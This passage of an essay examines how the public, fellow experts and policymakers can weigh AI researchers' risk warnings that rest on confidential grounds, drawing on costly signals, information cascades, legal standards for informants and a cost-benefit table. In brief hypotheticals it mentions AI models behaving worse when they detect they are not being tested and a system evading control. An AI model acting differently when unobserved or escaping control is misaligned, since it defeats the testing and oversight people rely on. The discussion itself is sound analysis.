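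Bull and Watson distinguish the face value of a piece of evidence, such as the fact that a video exists, from what the decision to disclose it suggests about the person disclosing it. They recommend that courts exclude evidence when its face value is the weaker of the two. A bare report of private grounds has no face value, since anyone can make one. A careful researcher may keep quiet because she expects people to think she is bluffing about secret reasons, while a careless one speaks up. A listener who doesn't know which of them is more likely to speak has good reason to leave his probability unchanged.

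### Giving up equity

A speaker can be more convincing by making a sacrifice that most people would refuse to make if they did not believe what it conveys. Such an act is called a costly signal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement clause. Time put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He kept it because OpenAI backed down, but this hardly weakens the signal, since when he refused, he did not know that he would keep it.

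Kokotajlo's refusal preserved his freedom to criticize, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so listeners still had to take his private grounds on trust. He did say, in general terms, that he left because he had gradually lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders could handle AGI responsibly.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after training models there for four months. He had previously done similar work at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic staff receive their equity only after six months, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Mills contrasts him with earlier researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly. He could therefore profit a little if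 alarming talk raises the value of AI companies, as cynics suspect, but he was speaking against his own interest if it lowers their value.

Both men have given listeners good reason to think them sincere, but a sacrifice of this kind cannot show that they are right. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals that are equally hard for every speaker to send from those whose difficulty depends on what the speaker is or knows. In Michael Spence's classic model of the second kind, a degree shows ability because less able students find it harder to get. Giving up $2 million is as hard for someone with good grounds as for someone who is equally convinced but mistaken. It may be easier for anyone who expects a catastrophe soon, because they will not expect to enjoy the money for long.

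In the earlier example, one of 100 researchers without good grounds would lie and nine would be honestly mistaken, and the researcher's report raised the listener's estimate from 10 to 29 per cent. Suppose she also resigns and gives up her shares, that no liar would do this, and that sincere people are equally likely to do it whether their grounds are good or bad. The listener can now rule out the liar but not the nine, so his estimate should rise only to 30 per cent. A more cynical listener, who thought that 30 of the 100 would lie, would have reached only 15 per cent after the report, and her sacrifice should take him to 30 as well. A sacrifice should therefore matter most to listeners who suspected fraud, and hardly affect those who already thought the speaker honest but doubted her judgement.

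Kokotajlo's later forecasts are an example. In April 2025 the nonprofit he leads, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at everything around the end of 2027. By November of that year his own median estimate for AGI had moved into the 2030s. There is no need to doubt that he was sincere both times. He has also had successes, and the journalist Kevin Roose called a number of the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 prescient. A listener can count that record in his favor, separately from the money he was willing to lose.

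Coxon's statement also needs to be divided into parts. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, a report in International Business Times Australia, quotes his claim that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior people often soften this for the press but express fear in private. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues said, and he could report it without any skill at forecasting. One colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed part of his account by publicly putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

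Listeners can be fairly confident that many of Coxon's colleagues are afraid, but they can infer less about whether the fear is justified. Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious company, and people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply there. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, although they work on comparable systems. If secret test results were the main cause of the fear, it would probably be spread more evenly across the companies, though each company runs its own tests. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. An outsider can assess that argument about incentives without trusting him.

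### Who gains from saying what

Taylor wrote about motives to exaggerate, but the same people often have motives to play the danger down.

| Speaker | Motives to overstate the danger | Motives to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | A dangerous product sounds powerful; strict rules might burden smaller rivals more | Customers, investors and regulators may take fright; a warning may reappear in a lawsuit |
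| Safety organizations | Donors give more to urgent causes; staff have built careers on the problem | Officials may dismiss people who sound extreme |
| Critics of the warnings | Colleagues may shun people who doubt AI's progress | They would have to retract in public; some work for firms that regulation would hurt |
| Departing staff | Attention, a new public role, or a grudge | Remaining equity, confidentiality duties and future employers |

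The motives of company heads are the hardest to judge. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the signatories included top executives of three leading AI companies. People who suspect marketing point out that a technology able to end the world must also be worth a great deal. But *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, argued that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and hold substantial information about risk that they do not publish. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and some said they feared retaliation. Anonymity protects signatories,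 but it also prevents listeners from looking up their records or seeing what they have risked.

A listener can weigh each of a company head's claims separately. "AGI is near" helps her raise money, so he should discount it most heavily if she is looking for investors. "AGI is dangerous" helps her in some ways and hurts her in others, so her motives give him less reason to discount it. "We can manage the danger" serves nearly all of the company's interests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* mentions Anthropic's recent promise to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The promise may well be sincere, but a company could easily say the same thing without meaning it, so outsiders should wait to see what Anthropic gives up.

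Critics face social pressure as well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the AI methods of his day in 1965, his MIT colleagues who worked in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with him but made a point of eating with him. Taylor thought that critics of deep learning were getting a milder form of this treatment in 2019. A listener will hear fewer doubts than researchers have if doubters are shunned, and fewer warnings if employees would lose their shares by speaking. Both pressures may operate in the same company, so the public silence of most of its staff is poor evidence for either side.

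## How fellow experts should respond

An expert who hears a colleague report private grounds is better placed to judge the report than journalists and voters are. She has already studied the public arguments, so she can often tell which of them his claim would overturn, and she can follow specialist reasons that outsiders can't. But unlike a journalist, she also has to ask why her colleague would have noticed something she missed if they are equally able and have read the same things.

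### Conee's argument

In *Peerage* (2009), the philosopher Earl Conee argues that when experts have long disagreed without any radically new data, one expert's report of an insight into which side is right gives her colleagues no reason to change their minds. If experts on the other side report an insight too, the two reports cancel out. If only one side reports an insight, wishful thinking explains it better than a genuine insight that equally able people have missed.

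*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* quotes the philosopher Phillip Bricker, who claims to know that merely possible things exist, although most philosophers disagree and he has no argument that would force them to change their minds. He writes with unusual frankness, "The light of reason, I simply conclude, shines on me and not on them." Any of his opponents could say the same to him. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about van Inwagen and Lewis, whose positions look perfectly symmetrical from outside, so the post could just as well have warned readers against disagreeing with van Inwagen.

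Conee's explanation of one-sided reports depends on how easily other experts would have had the insight if it were real. Suppose ten equally able experts have studied a question and exactly one reports an insight. Each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting one by mistake. If half of all such experts would find a real insight, getting exactly one report is about 49 times as likely when there is no insight to find as when there is one. If only one expert in a hundred would find it, getting exactly one report is about equally likely either way.

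The argument works well against insights that able people ought to reach, and badly against insights that take a rare combination of talent and experience. But someone who claims such a combination is claiming an advantage over his colleagues on this question, so they can reasonably ask him what the special experience was.

The dispute about AI is not much like the ones Conee had in mind. Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years, using much the same arguments and evidence. People have worried about uncontrollable machines for decades, but machines that can hold a conversation or carry out a long task alone are only a few years old, and companies keep building new ones. Someone has to be the first to see each new piece of evidence, and colleagues who haven't noticed it may not have looked yet.

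Wishful thinking is also a less natural explanation for a report of danger, since few people want AI to kill them. But someone reporting danger may want to feel important, to raise money (as Taylor implied by alleging a scam), or to be proved right after twenty years of public claims. A colleague who suspects such a motive should name it and explain why she thinks it is influencing the report.

Some reports in the AI dispute fit Conee's description fairly well. When Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could see a deep connection between solving hard problems and pursuing goals, he relied largely on long practice with general ideas such as expected utility, and cited no new experiment. Economists and philosophers have studied expected utility since the 1940s, and many able people know the theory thoroughly but do not see in it what he sees. This counts against his insight, though less than it would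 in an argument about free will, because few of those people have spent much time asking how the theory applies to machines.

Conee's argument has no force against confidential facts. An employee can read an unreleased model's test results because she has access to them, not because she has more insight than her peers. Her colleagues' failure to see what she saw is no evidence against her, so they have to consider whether she had access and how well she reads such tests. Opposing reports of confidential facts also need not cancel out. If two employees of different companies say they have seen results that support opposite conclusions, their colleagues may have to keep their current views for now. But somebody who saw both sets of results might find that, taken together, they strongly support one conclusion.

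### Exchanging verdicts and keeping the evidence

Experts who share only their conclusions can miss what their combined evidence shows. For example, Maria and Tom might each look at one of two hidden coins to judge whether the coins match. Maria sees heads and Tom sees tails. Neither observation alone is evidence about whether the coins match, so each of them gives a match a probability of 50 per cent. When they compare these verdicts, they agree, so no theory of how peers should respond to disagreement gives them a reason to change their minds. If they had told each other what they saw, they would both have known that the coins didn't match.

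Suppose Maria had said, "I have seen one of the coins, but I can't tell you what it showed." Her report has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so Tom would ignore it if he asked only how much it should change his confidence. But he has the other half of the answer, and her report should prompt him to look for a way to combine her half with his.

Verdicts work much better in other cases. Suppose the claim is that two coins both show heads, which starts at 25 per cent. Maria looks at one coin and Tom at the other. Each sees heads and says "50 per cent". Someone who had seen tails would have said zero, so each can work out what the other saw, and both should become certain. If they had averaged their estimates, they would have stayed at 50 per cent. A verdict is therefore as good as the evidence when a colleague can work out the evidence from it. That is rarely possible in the AI dispute, because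 a researcher could arrive at a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe in many ways.

AI researchers could end up like Maria and Tom. Researchers at one company might find that their models behave worse when the models can tell that nobody is testing them, but not worry because they assume models can seldom tell. Researchers at another company might find that their models can nearly always tell when nobody is testing them, and regard this as a curiosity. Each group could honestly inform the other that it had seen nothing alarming.

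Experts should therefore ask one another for pieces of evidence as well as conclusions, even when the pieces look trivial. A researcher who could never hand over a test might still be free to answer yes or no to "Can your models tell when you are testing them?" If she isn't, both groups could show what they have to a trusted intermediary. In the coin example, an intermediary could announce only whether the coins match. The public wouldn't learn what either coin showed, although Maria and Tom could each work out the other's. Sometimes the combination itself is dangerous, as when a researcher expects powerful AI soon because two existing techniques would fit together. Experts should then choose the intermediary as carefully as they would choose whom to tell directly.

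### Letting a colleague explain later

A colleague who can't explain a claim today may be able to next month, and people who work together can keep track of how often this happens. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Ray Arnold (2018) describes many conversations with Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch would say something that sounded ridiculous, and Arnold would argue with him for an hour or two before deciding it made sense. After enough of these conversations, Arnold learned to give Critch the benefit of the doubt.

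Arnold's habit seems sensible, but he was measuring how often Critch could persuade him. A very persuasive person who was often wrong would have produced the same record. Arnold could have improved the record by noting which of Critch's claims later held up against something other than Arnold's own impression.

Ben Pace, who worked with Arnold on LessWrong, gave similar credit to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For some years he recommended donating to it without understanding its technical research, because he had read the philosophical work that led to the research and found it coherent. Then MIRI published a series of posts on "embedded agency", the problem of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. For the first time, he felt he understood what the researchers were doing. Pace thought it was healthy for MIRI to alternate between private concentration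 and public explanation. Other experts can likewise act on a group's word for a while and trust it less if the explanation never comes.

Hunches are the hardest grounds to explain, even with time. Pace wrote about MIRI in a 2019 question thread held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In the same thread, a staff member said that when he wanted to know why a colleague was excited about a line of research, it helped to try to feel some of the excitement himself. He found that this made it easier for people to share vague intuitions about which questions were worth asking. This is only his impression, and another participant doubted that the conversational exercises CFAR had used to train the skill gave reliable feedback or would carry over to anything else. Still, an expert loses little by trying it, as long as she then returns to her own view and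 checks whether she has learned a reason or only come to share the excitement.

### How much do insiders know?

Private access matters most if insiders know a great deal that other experts don't. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated the value of such access in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He compared a job at a leading AI company, with all its private information, to a crystal ball that told him everything he would otherwise know some months later. His median guess was that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job in making AI go well.

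The figure is for someone who is already well connected. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours that most academics don't, so the gap would be wider for a researcher without those contacts. He says he isn't very sure of the figure. Company staff he asked gave broadly similar answers, but he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

Shlegeris thinks employees' biggest advantage is in knowing how companies train their models to behave and what goes wrong when they do. Outsiders know very little, for example, about how the leading companies give a model its character, or how they combine safety training with the training that makes it more capable. Employees can also better judge how their managers would react to evidence that a model was misbehaving. He knows some employees who moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they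 learned inside. Others told him that the private information made no great difference.

Employees used to have a clearer advantage in knowing what models could do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Its reasoning model o1 was much better than earlier models at some things, and an early version existed by November 2023, but the company did not release o1 until September 2024. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. When Shlegeris wrote, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model and did not plan to, but it had published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders can also be as surprised as anyone else. ChatGPT's builders did not foresee the public's reaction, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most employees of American companies had expected.

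Shlegeris considers technical secrets the least important of the three. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the companies' best, which suggests that the companies have few powerful secret techniques, and most of what researchers understand about misalignment doesn't depend on such details. He lists some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data before DeepMind published the result. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models that reason step by step.

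The estimate is an average over things a fellow expert will learn next week and things she may never learn, so she should not read it as a delay after which she will know what an insider knows today. If an employee hints that an unreleased model is remarkably capable, an outsider can often leave her own view roughly unchanged and look again in a few months. But if he hints that a safety method is failing, waiting may not help, because the company may never publish the details.

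If Shlegeris is right that companies hold little secret information that matters for safety, most of the fear that Coxon described among Anthropic's staff probably rests on evidence and arguments that outside experts can examine. An outsider who has examined them and is less afraid shouldn't assume that secret information explains the difference.

Shlegeris warns that all this may change. In the near term he expects the insiders' advantage to shrink, because companies are now under too much pressure to hold back a leading model for seven months. Later, one company might pull far ahead because its AI systems were speeding up its research. It would then feel less pressure to release them, gossip might stop, and two months of private knowledge could be worth far more than it is now. Companies may also sell more finished products that reveal less about the models inside them. Laws could make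 companies more open, and he mentions a California law that requires them to report every three months to a state office on the risks of models they use internally. On balance he expects the leading company to become more opaque, perhaps when outsiders most need to know what it is doing. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it starts to lengthen again, other experts should give more weight to what insiders report.

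### Running with the herd

Experts can also give such reports too much weight, especially when they infer their colleagues' beliefs from their behaviour. In December 2019, answering the user Riceissa's question about rumours in the same CFAR thread, Pace recalled that discussions of AI timelines had gone quiet around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in 2017. He said people seemed very worried but seldom explained why. Pace suspected that many of them believed AI was near because they had seen their leaders become frightened. He compared them to a herd running from a jaguar, in which most of the animals never check for the jaguar themselves.

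He had seen the same thing at English railway stations. When he was first off the train at an unfamiliar station, he sometimes guessed a direction and walked off confidently, and the other passengers followed him.

Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even if every animal in the herd is sensible. Suppose the chance that a jaguar is there is 50 per cent, and each animal's sense of smell is right 70 per cent of the time.

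1. The first animal smells a jaguar and runs.
2. The second smells one too and runs.
3. The third sees two animals running, which by itself makes a jaguar 84 per cent probable. If it smells nothing, the probability is still 70 per cent, so it runs whatever it smells.
4. The fourth animal can therefore learn nothing from the third, and neither can any animal after it.

A hundred running animals are then no stronger evidence than the first two. In 9 per cent of cases where there is no jaguar, the first two will both think they smell one, and the whole herd will run. If each animal could have called out what it smelled, a hundred reports would have shown almost beyond doubt whether there was a jaguar.

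As Pace says, following people you trust is often rational, and it is fine to keep some secrets. He was worried because the belief that AI was near had persuaded people to change their plans urgently, while many well-informed people at several organizations were advising others not to share the information needed to judge that belief. Until then, he wrote, the community had shared its reasoning openly for more than a decade.

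Arnold had openly described his own part in this. Between 2016 and 2018 he had gone from expecting human-level AI in 25 to 100 years to thinking ten years plausible and thirty quite likely. A "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of the new estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that those people were caught in a runaway cascade. He also had reasons of his own. AI had learned to play games faster than most people expected, and companies were building special computer chips for it.

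Arnold said how much he had borrowed, so his readers could avoid counting him as another independent witness. Experts could go further and give two figures for their confidence in a claim, one based only on evidence they have examined themselves and one that also takes other people's views into account. Colleagues should use only the first when counting how many experts support the claim.

Borrowed estimates also go out of date without anyone noticing. Pace mentioned that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been giving AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 ever since 2011. One participant was surprised that the figure had not changed, since in 2011 Legg had apparently also given AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, and it had not arrived by then. Another replied that AI might have developed about as fast as Legg expected. If nothing else had changed, the lack of AGI by 2018 should have reduced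 his figure for 2028 to about 44 per cent. Pace then realized he couldn't find a recent quotation, and thought somebody closer to the field had probably told him that Legg still held the view. Without Legg's reasons, nobody in the discussion could say whether the old figure was still a good one.

The herd of 2017 to 2019 seems to have moved in the right direction, since Arnold's 2018 figures now look much better than his 2016 ones. But as with the organization Taylor criticized, a lucky guess would look just as good. Someone who replied to Pace had changed their mind about timelines and come to think the estimates were mostly noise.

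### Guessing at secrets that may not exist

When colleagues seem frightened and won't say why, people may invent a reason for them. Riceissa had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were highly confident that AI would arrive very soon and probably end in disaster. An anonymous post explained the leaders' confidence by claiming that Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google Brain, had misled them. Pace had heard a milder version from people who attended the 2017 conference. They said Amodei had talked a lot about short timelines there, and that now everyone was scared, including MIRI.

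Two participants rejected the story. One called it not even remotely reasonable to say that MIRI's staff deferred to Amodei on timelines, and the other, who had lived with Amodei, did not recognize the motives the post ascribed to him. Their word isn't conclusive, since they may have wanted to defend friends. But Pace was surprised, and admitted that he had held the rumour as "a sort-of-belief" for about two years, although he had never heard it from anyone at MIRI.

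He could have checked it against what the institute had published. In 2017 its staff had no consensus on timelines and had raised their probability of AGI before 2035 only moderately. In 2018 it reported significant uncertainty and disagreement on the subject. Yudkowsky had publicly explained how the success of DeepMind's Go programs changed his mind. Riceissa thought these statements did not sound like the rumoured private views. That is a fair reason to ask more questions, but a poor reason to believe in a particular hidden source.

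Arnold made a subtler version of the same mistake. He argued that people should expect more progress than they can see because companies don't share everything they are working on. But outsiders already knew that companies kept secrets, and a sensible forecast would have allowed for it. He also pointed out that DeepMind's last few announcements had surprised many people. This was better evidence, because it suggested that outsiders had been allowing too little for what they couldn't see. An expert can adjust for this by checking how far past announcements exceeded her forecasts and raising the next one by about that much.

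## How policymakers should respond

An expert who doubts a colleague's hidden reasons can at least study the public ones. A minister or legislator often cannot judge either, and he has to defend his decisions to voters, to the companies he regulates and sometimes to a court. Telling them that a researcher had reasons she couldn't share will do little to persuade them, so he needs reasons for trusting her that he can state publicly.

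The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thinks that although laypeople lack an expert's evidence, they can sometimes have reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than her opponent. He was answering John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson lacks that evidence.

### Choosing between experts

When two experts disagree, Goldman suggests considering their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. Withholding reasons weakens some of these tests much more than others.

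Unshareable evidence weakens the test of arguments most. Even in an open debate, a novice can seldom tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which argues against Goldman's way of framing the question, agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves. Goldman thinks a novice can still notice that one expert rebuts every point while her opponent leaves some unanswered, and can treat this as a sign of greater knowledge. That sign is unreliable when evidence is confidential, because nobody can rebut what they haven't seen, and an expert can meet any objection by saying "I have an answer to that, but it's confidential." A minister should therefore judge the debate on the public arguments alone, and weigh the confidential answer separately by how far he trusts the speaker.

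Other experts' agreement is evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the researcher is right. Suppose a colleague repeats the researcher's opinion 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is true. Her support then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. If she would agree 80 per cent of the time when the researcher is right and 20 per cent when the researcher is wrong, her support multiplies the odds that the opinion is true by four. Goldman calls the first kind of colleague a "non-discriminating reflector", and shows that she need not be a blind follower. She might agree only 40 per cent of the time, and her support would still add nothing if she were equally likely to agree with a false opinion. Colleagues who haven't seen the private grounds are non-discriminating reflectors with respect to those grounds, however many of them sign a letter. The minister should ask each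 supporter whether she has examined the material herself and what she would have said if it had been weak.

Credentials establish less when a researcher cannot share her evidence. They can show that she was able to understand the evidence, but not that it exists. Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses suggests what else to check. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. Likewise, a minister can find out whether an employee who is worried about a system worked on it, and which test results the employee could open.

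A policymaker can also examine a speaker's interests without seeing her reasons. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a gap that wide is still a reason for caution. This test works best when only one side has something to gain. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what to do when every available expert may be biased, and suspects that this is our usual situation. It is the usual situation in the dispute about AI, where speakers often have conflicting motives.

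Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't judge an expert's claims now may still be able to check them later, because a claim can be beyond laypeople at one time and obvious to them afterward. Only specialists can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Such a record is just as useful when the expert never explains herself. The difficulty, as with the forecasters discussed earlier, is that nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe.

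### What courts require

Judges have long dealt with withheld reasons. American police often ask for search warrants on the word of informants they won't name. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964) and *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), led many courts to require the officer to show both how the informant got his information and why the judge should think him truthful or his information reliable. Some courts treated these as separate requirements, so even a very honest informant's honesty could not make up for his failure to say how he knew.

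The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that rigid version in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Susan Gates of dealing in drugs. It said that Susan would drive their car to Florida on 3 May, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the trunk. The Court was inclined to agree with the Illinois courts that the letter alone could not justify a search, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how he or she knew. But a detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida for 5 May. Federal agents saw him go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates and, the next morning, drive north with a woman in a car with his license plate. The judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

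None of the details the police confirmed was a crime, and the letter wrongly said that Susan would fly home. But few people outside the couple's circle would have known about the trip, so the confirmed details showed that the writer had inside knowledge, which made the accusation easier to believe. A minister can use the same test when an employee can't reveal a result but can safely mention something harmless that only an insider would know, such as when the company will delay a product. If she is right, he has good reason to think she has seen what she claims to have seen, though not that she has understood it.

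The Court also held that strength in one respect can compensate for weakness in another. An informant whose predictions about local crime have been unusually reliable need not fully explain how he knows about the crime he is now reporting. If a plainly honest citizen reports a crime and would face prosecution for making it up, a judge need not look hard at how she knows. The threat of prosecution, like a resignation that costs someone her shares, discourages lying but does not prevent honest mistakes.

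Courts are less forgiving of expert witnesses, who can usually explain their reasoning. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in the transformers he had worked on. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice had developed tumours after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, because the law does not oblige a judge to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's bare assertion. The experts had shown their data but not how it led to their conclusion.

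The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs expert testimony in federal courts and allows for expertise that comes from practice. A police officer may explain drug dealers' code words, and the committee notes printed with the rule quote the Supreme Court's example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how she has applied it reliably to the facts. The judge must do more than take her word for it. She must show that her methods are more likely than not reliable, but she does not have to prove that she is right. The notes add that forensic experts with subjective methods should avoid claiming complete certainty, and that judges should, if possible, learn how often a method gives wrong results.

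A researcher with a hunch she can't put into words could still meet much of this standard. She could say what she has practiced, what feedback she received, how often earlier hunches of the same sort failed, and why this case resembles those. Yudkowsky's homework on expected utility would be weak evidence of that resemblance, since it trains a different skill. The rule also depends on somebody objecting, because a trial judge need not make findings under it otherwise, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). A minister who hears a confidential warning with no opponent present has to raise the objections himself.

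In Britain since the late 1990s, when the government has relied on secret intelligence to deport someone as a threat to national security, a security-cleared lawyer known as a special advocate has been able to see the evidence and argue against it on that person's behalf. In one such case in 2006, it emerged that the secret evidence against two men claimed each had used the same false passport, in ways that could not both be true. Neither file alone would have given a judge reason to doubt the claim, but the same special advocate was acting in both cases, which brought the contradiction to light.

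The main weakness of the arrangement is that a special advocate who has seen the secret material generally can't discuss it with the person she represents, who may be the only one able to say, for instance, that he was in hospital that day. In *Home Secretary v. AF* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough about the allegations to answer them. The government could still withhold its sources, but it could not rely on a case if it kept the core of that case secret. Similarly, a researcher who asks for restrictions on a company's system should have to tell the company's engineers at least what kind of failure she alleges, because they may know of a simple explanation for what she saw.

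### The cost of demanding reasons

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a serious case against pressing experts too hard to explain themselves. Outsiders can't assess many of an expert's real reasons, and some reasons, such as a pediatrician's sense at a glance that a baby is ailing, can't be explained at all. Experts who must justify what they do to the public come under pressure to offer reasons the public will accept. They may invent such reasons and carry on as before, or stop doing anything they can't publicly defend. Worst of all, they may adopt the public reasons as their own and lose sight of the better ones.

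Nguyen's examples mostly concern numbers that outsiders can easily check. Charity Navigator rates American charities, and for years it relied on how little of their income they spent on administration. This pushed charities to hire too few people to do their work well. The US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would appear to be failing.

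Something similar could happen with AI. If ministers considered only dangers that came with a score on a standard test, a researcher worried about something harder to measure might drop the subject or work on a measurable danger instead. Over time, her company might learn a great deal about the dangers regulators ask about and little about any others.

Most of the experts Nguyen discusses want to be free to do their own jobs well. A researcher who follows an unexplained hunch in choosing her next experiment needs the same freedom, and nobody should make her defend the choice to a parliamentary committee. But when she asks a government to delay a rival's product, she wants to burden people who never agreed to trust her, and they are entitled to ask for more justification. Her answer need not go to everyone. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* discusses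 a taxonomy in which the audience for transparency depends partly on its purpose, so information meant to improve policy goes to policymakers.

Nguyen prefers oversight by fellow experts because they are less likely to misunderstand. But he admits that the closer overseers are to the people they oversee, the less reason the public has to trust them. This is a particular problem for AI, where many of the people able to judge a private argument have worked for the same few companies, share friends with their staff, or hope for a job there. Even if the public never sees the evidence, it can reasonably ask who the overseers are, who pays them, and whether they ever disagree with the people they check.

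### Believing a little and acting accordingly

A minister has to decide which precautions are worth taking, given how probable the danger now seems, and he can do so before deciding whether the researcher is right. In the running example, the researcher's report raises his probability that a new AI system will evade control from 10 per cent to 29 per cent if her false-report rate is 0.1, but only to 14 per cent if it is 0.4. If he saw good grounds himself, his probability would rise to about 53 per cent.

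Suppose that losing control of the system would do $100 billion of damage, and that a policymaker can choose one of three measures. Paying inspectors to watch the system closely would cost $0.5 billion and prevent a tenth of the expected damage. Delaying its release for six months of testing would cost $10 billion and prevent half. Banning it would cost $28 billion in lost benefits and prevent nine-tenths. These figures are invented. The table gives each measure's expected benefit minus its cost, in billions of dollars.

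| Measure | At 10% | At 14% | At 29% | At 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | +0.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| Six-month delay | −5 | −3 | +4.5 | +16.5 |
| Ban | −19 | −15.4 | −1.9 | +19.7 |

Inspection was already worthwhile before she spoke. A report from a speaker who often makes mistakes only strengthens the case for it. A report from a more reliable speaker justifies the delay, which would waste money at 14 per cent. Only the evidence itself would justify a ban. So the minister can take her seriously and still refuse her request, and she shouldn't conclude from the refusal that he thinks she is lying.

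The table also shows how much it would be worth to check her grounds. After her report there is about a 51 per cent chance that they are good. If a trusted intermediary could settle this without error and found them good, the minister would choose the ban and gain $19.7 billion. If they were not good, his probability would fall to about 4.5 per cent, too low to justify even inspection. On average he would gain about $10 billion, compared with $4.5 billion if he ordered the delay now. Checking would therefore be worth more than $5 billion, and would surely cost far less. In most cases, the best response to a credible report of private grounds is to pay somebody to look at them, with a short delay in the meantime if looking takes time. Judges treat informants in much the same way, since a corroborated tip can justify a search, but prosecutors still have to prove the crime.

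High stakes don't make a report more credible, though some people think the stakes in AI are so high that none of this matters. If the damage were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the ban would beat both other measures even at a probability of 1 per cent. But then the minister should have banned the system on the public arguments, before the researcher said anything, and her private grounds would make no difference to the decision. With a false-report rate of 0.1, no report of hers can multiply his odds by more than eight, so a danger he had put at one in a million would rise to at most about eight in a million. He should judge her report by how much it changes those odds, not by the size of the possible disaster.

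Policies that respond to unverified reports also change who makes them. If an unverified warning could delay a product for six months, rivals, disgruntled employees and sincere but careless people would have more reason to issue one. The false-report rate might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the delay would no longer be justified. A government can avoid this by promising to inspect after every report, but to do nothing more expensive based on a report alone.

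A minister can also defend an inspection in public. He can say that an employee with access reported a serious danger, that she gained nothing by reporting it, and that the burden of an inspection is small compared with the harm she described. These are his own reasons for acting, and he can give them without anyone needing to see her evidence.

### Letting someone else look

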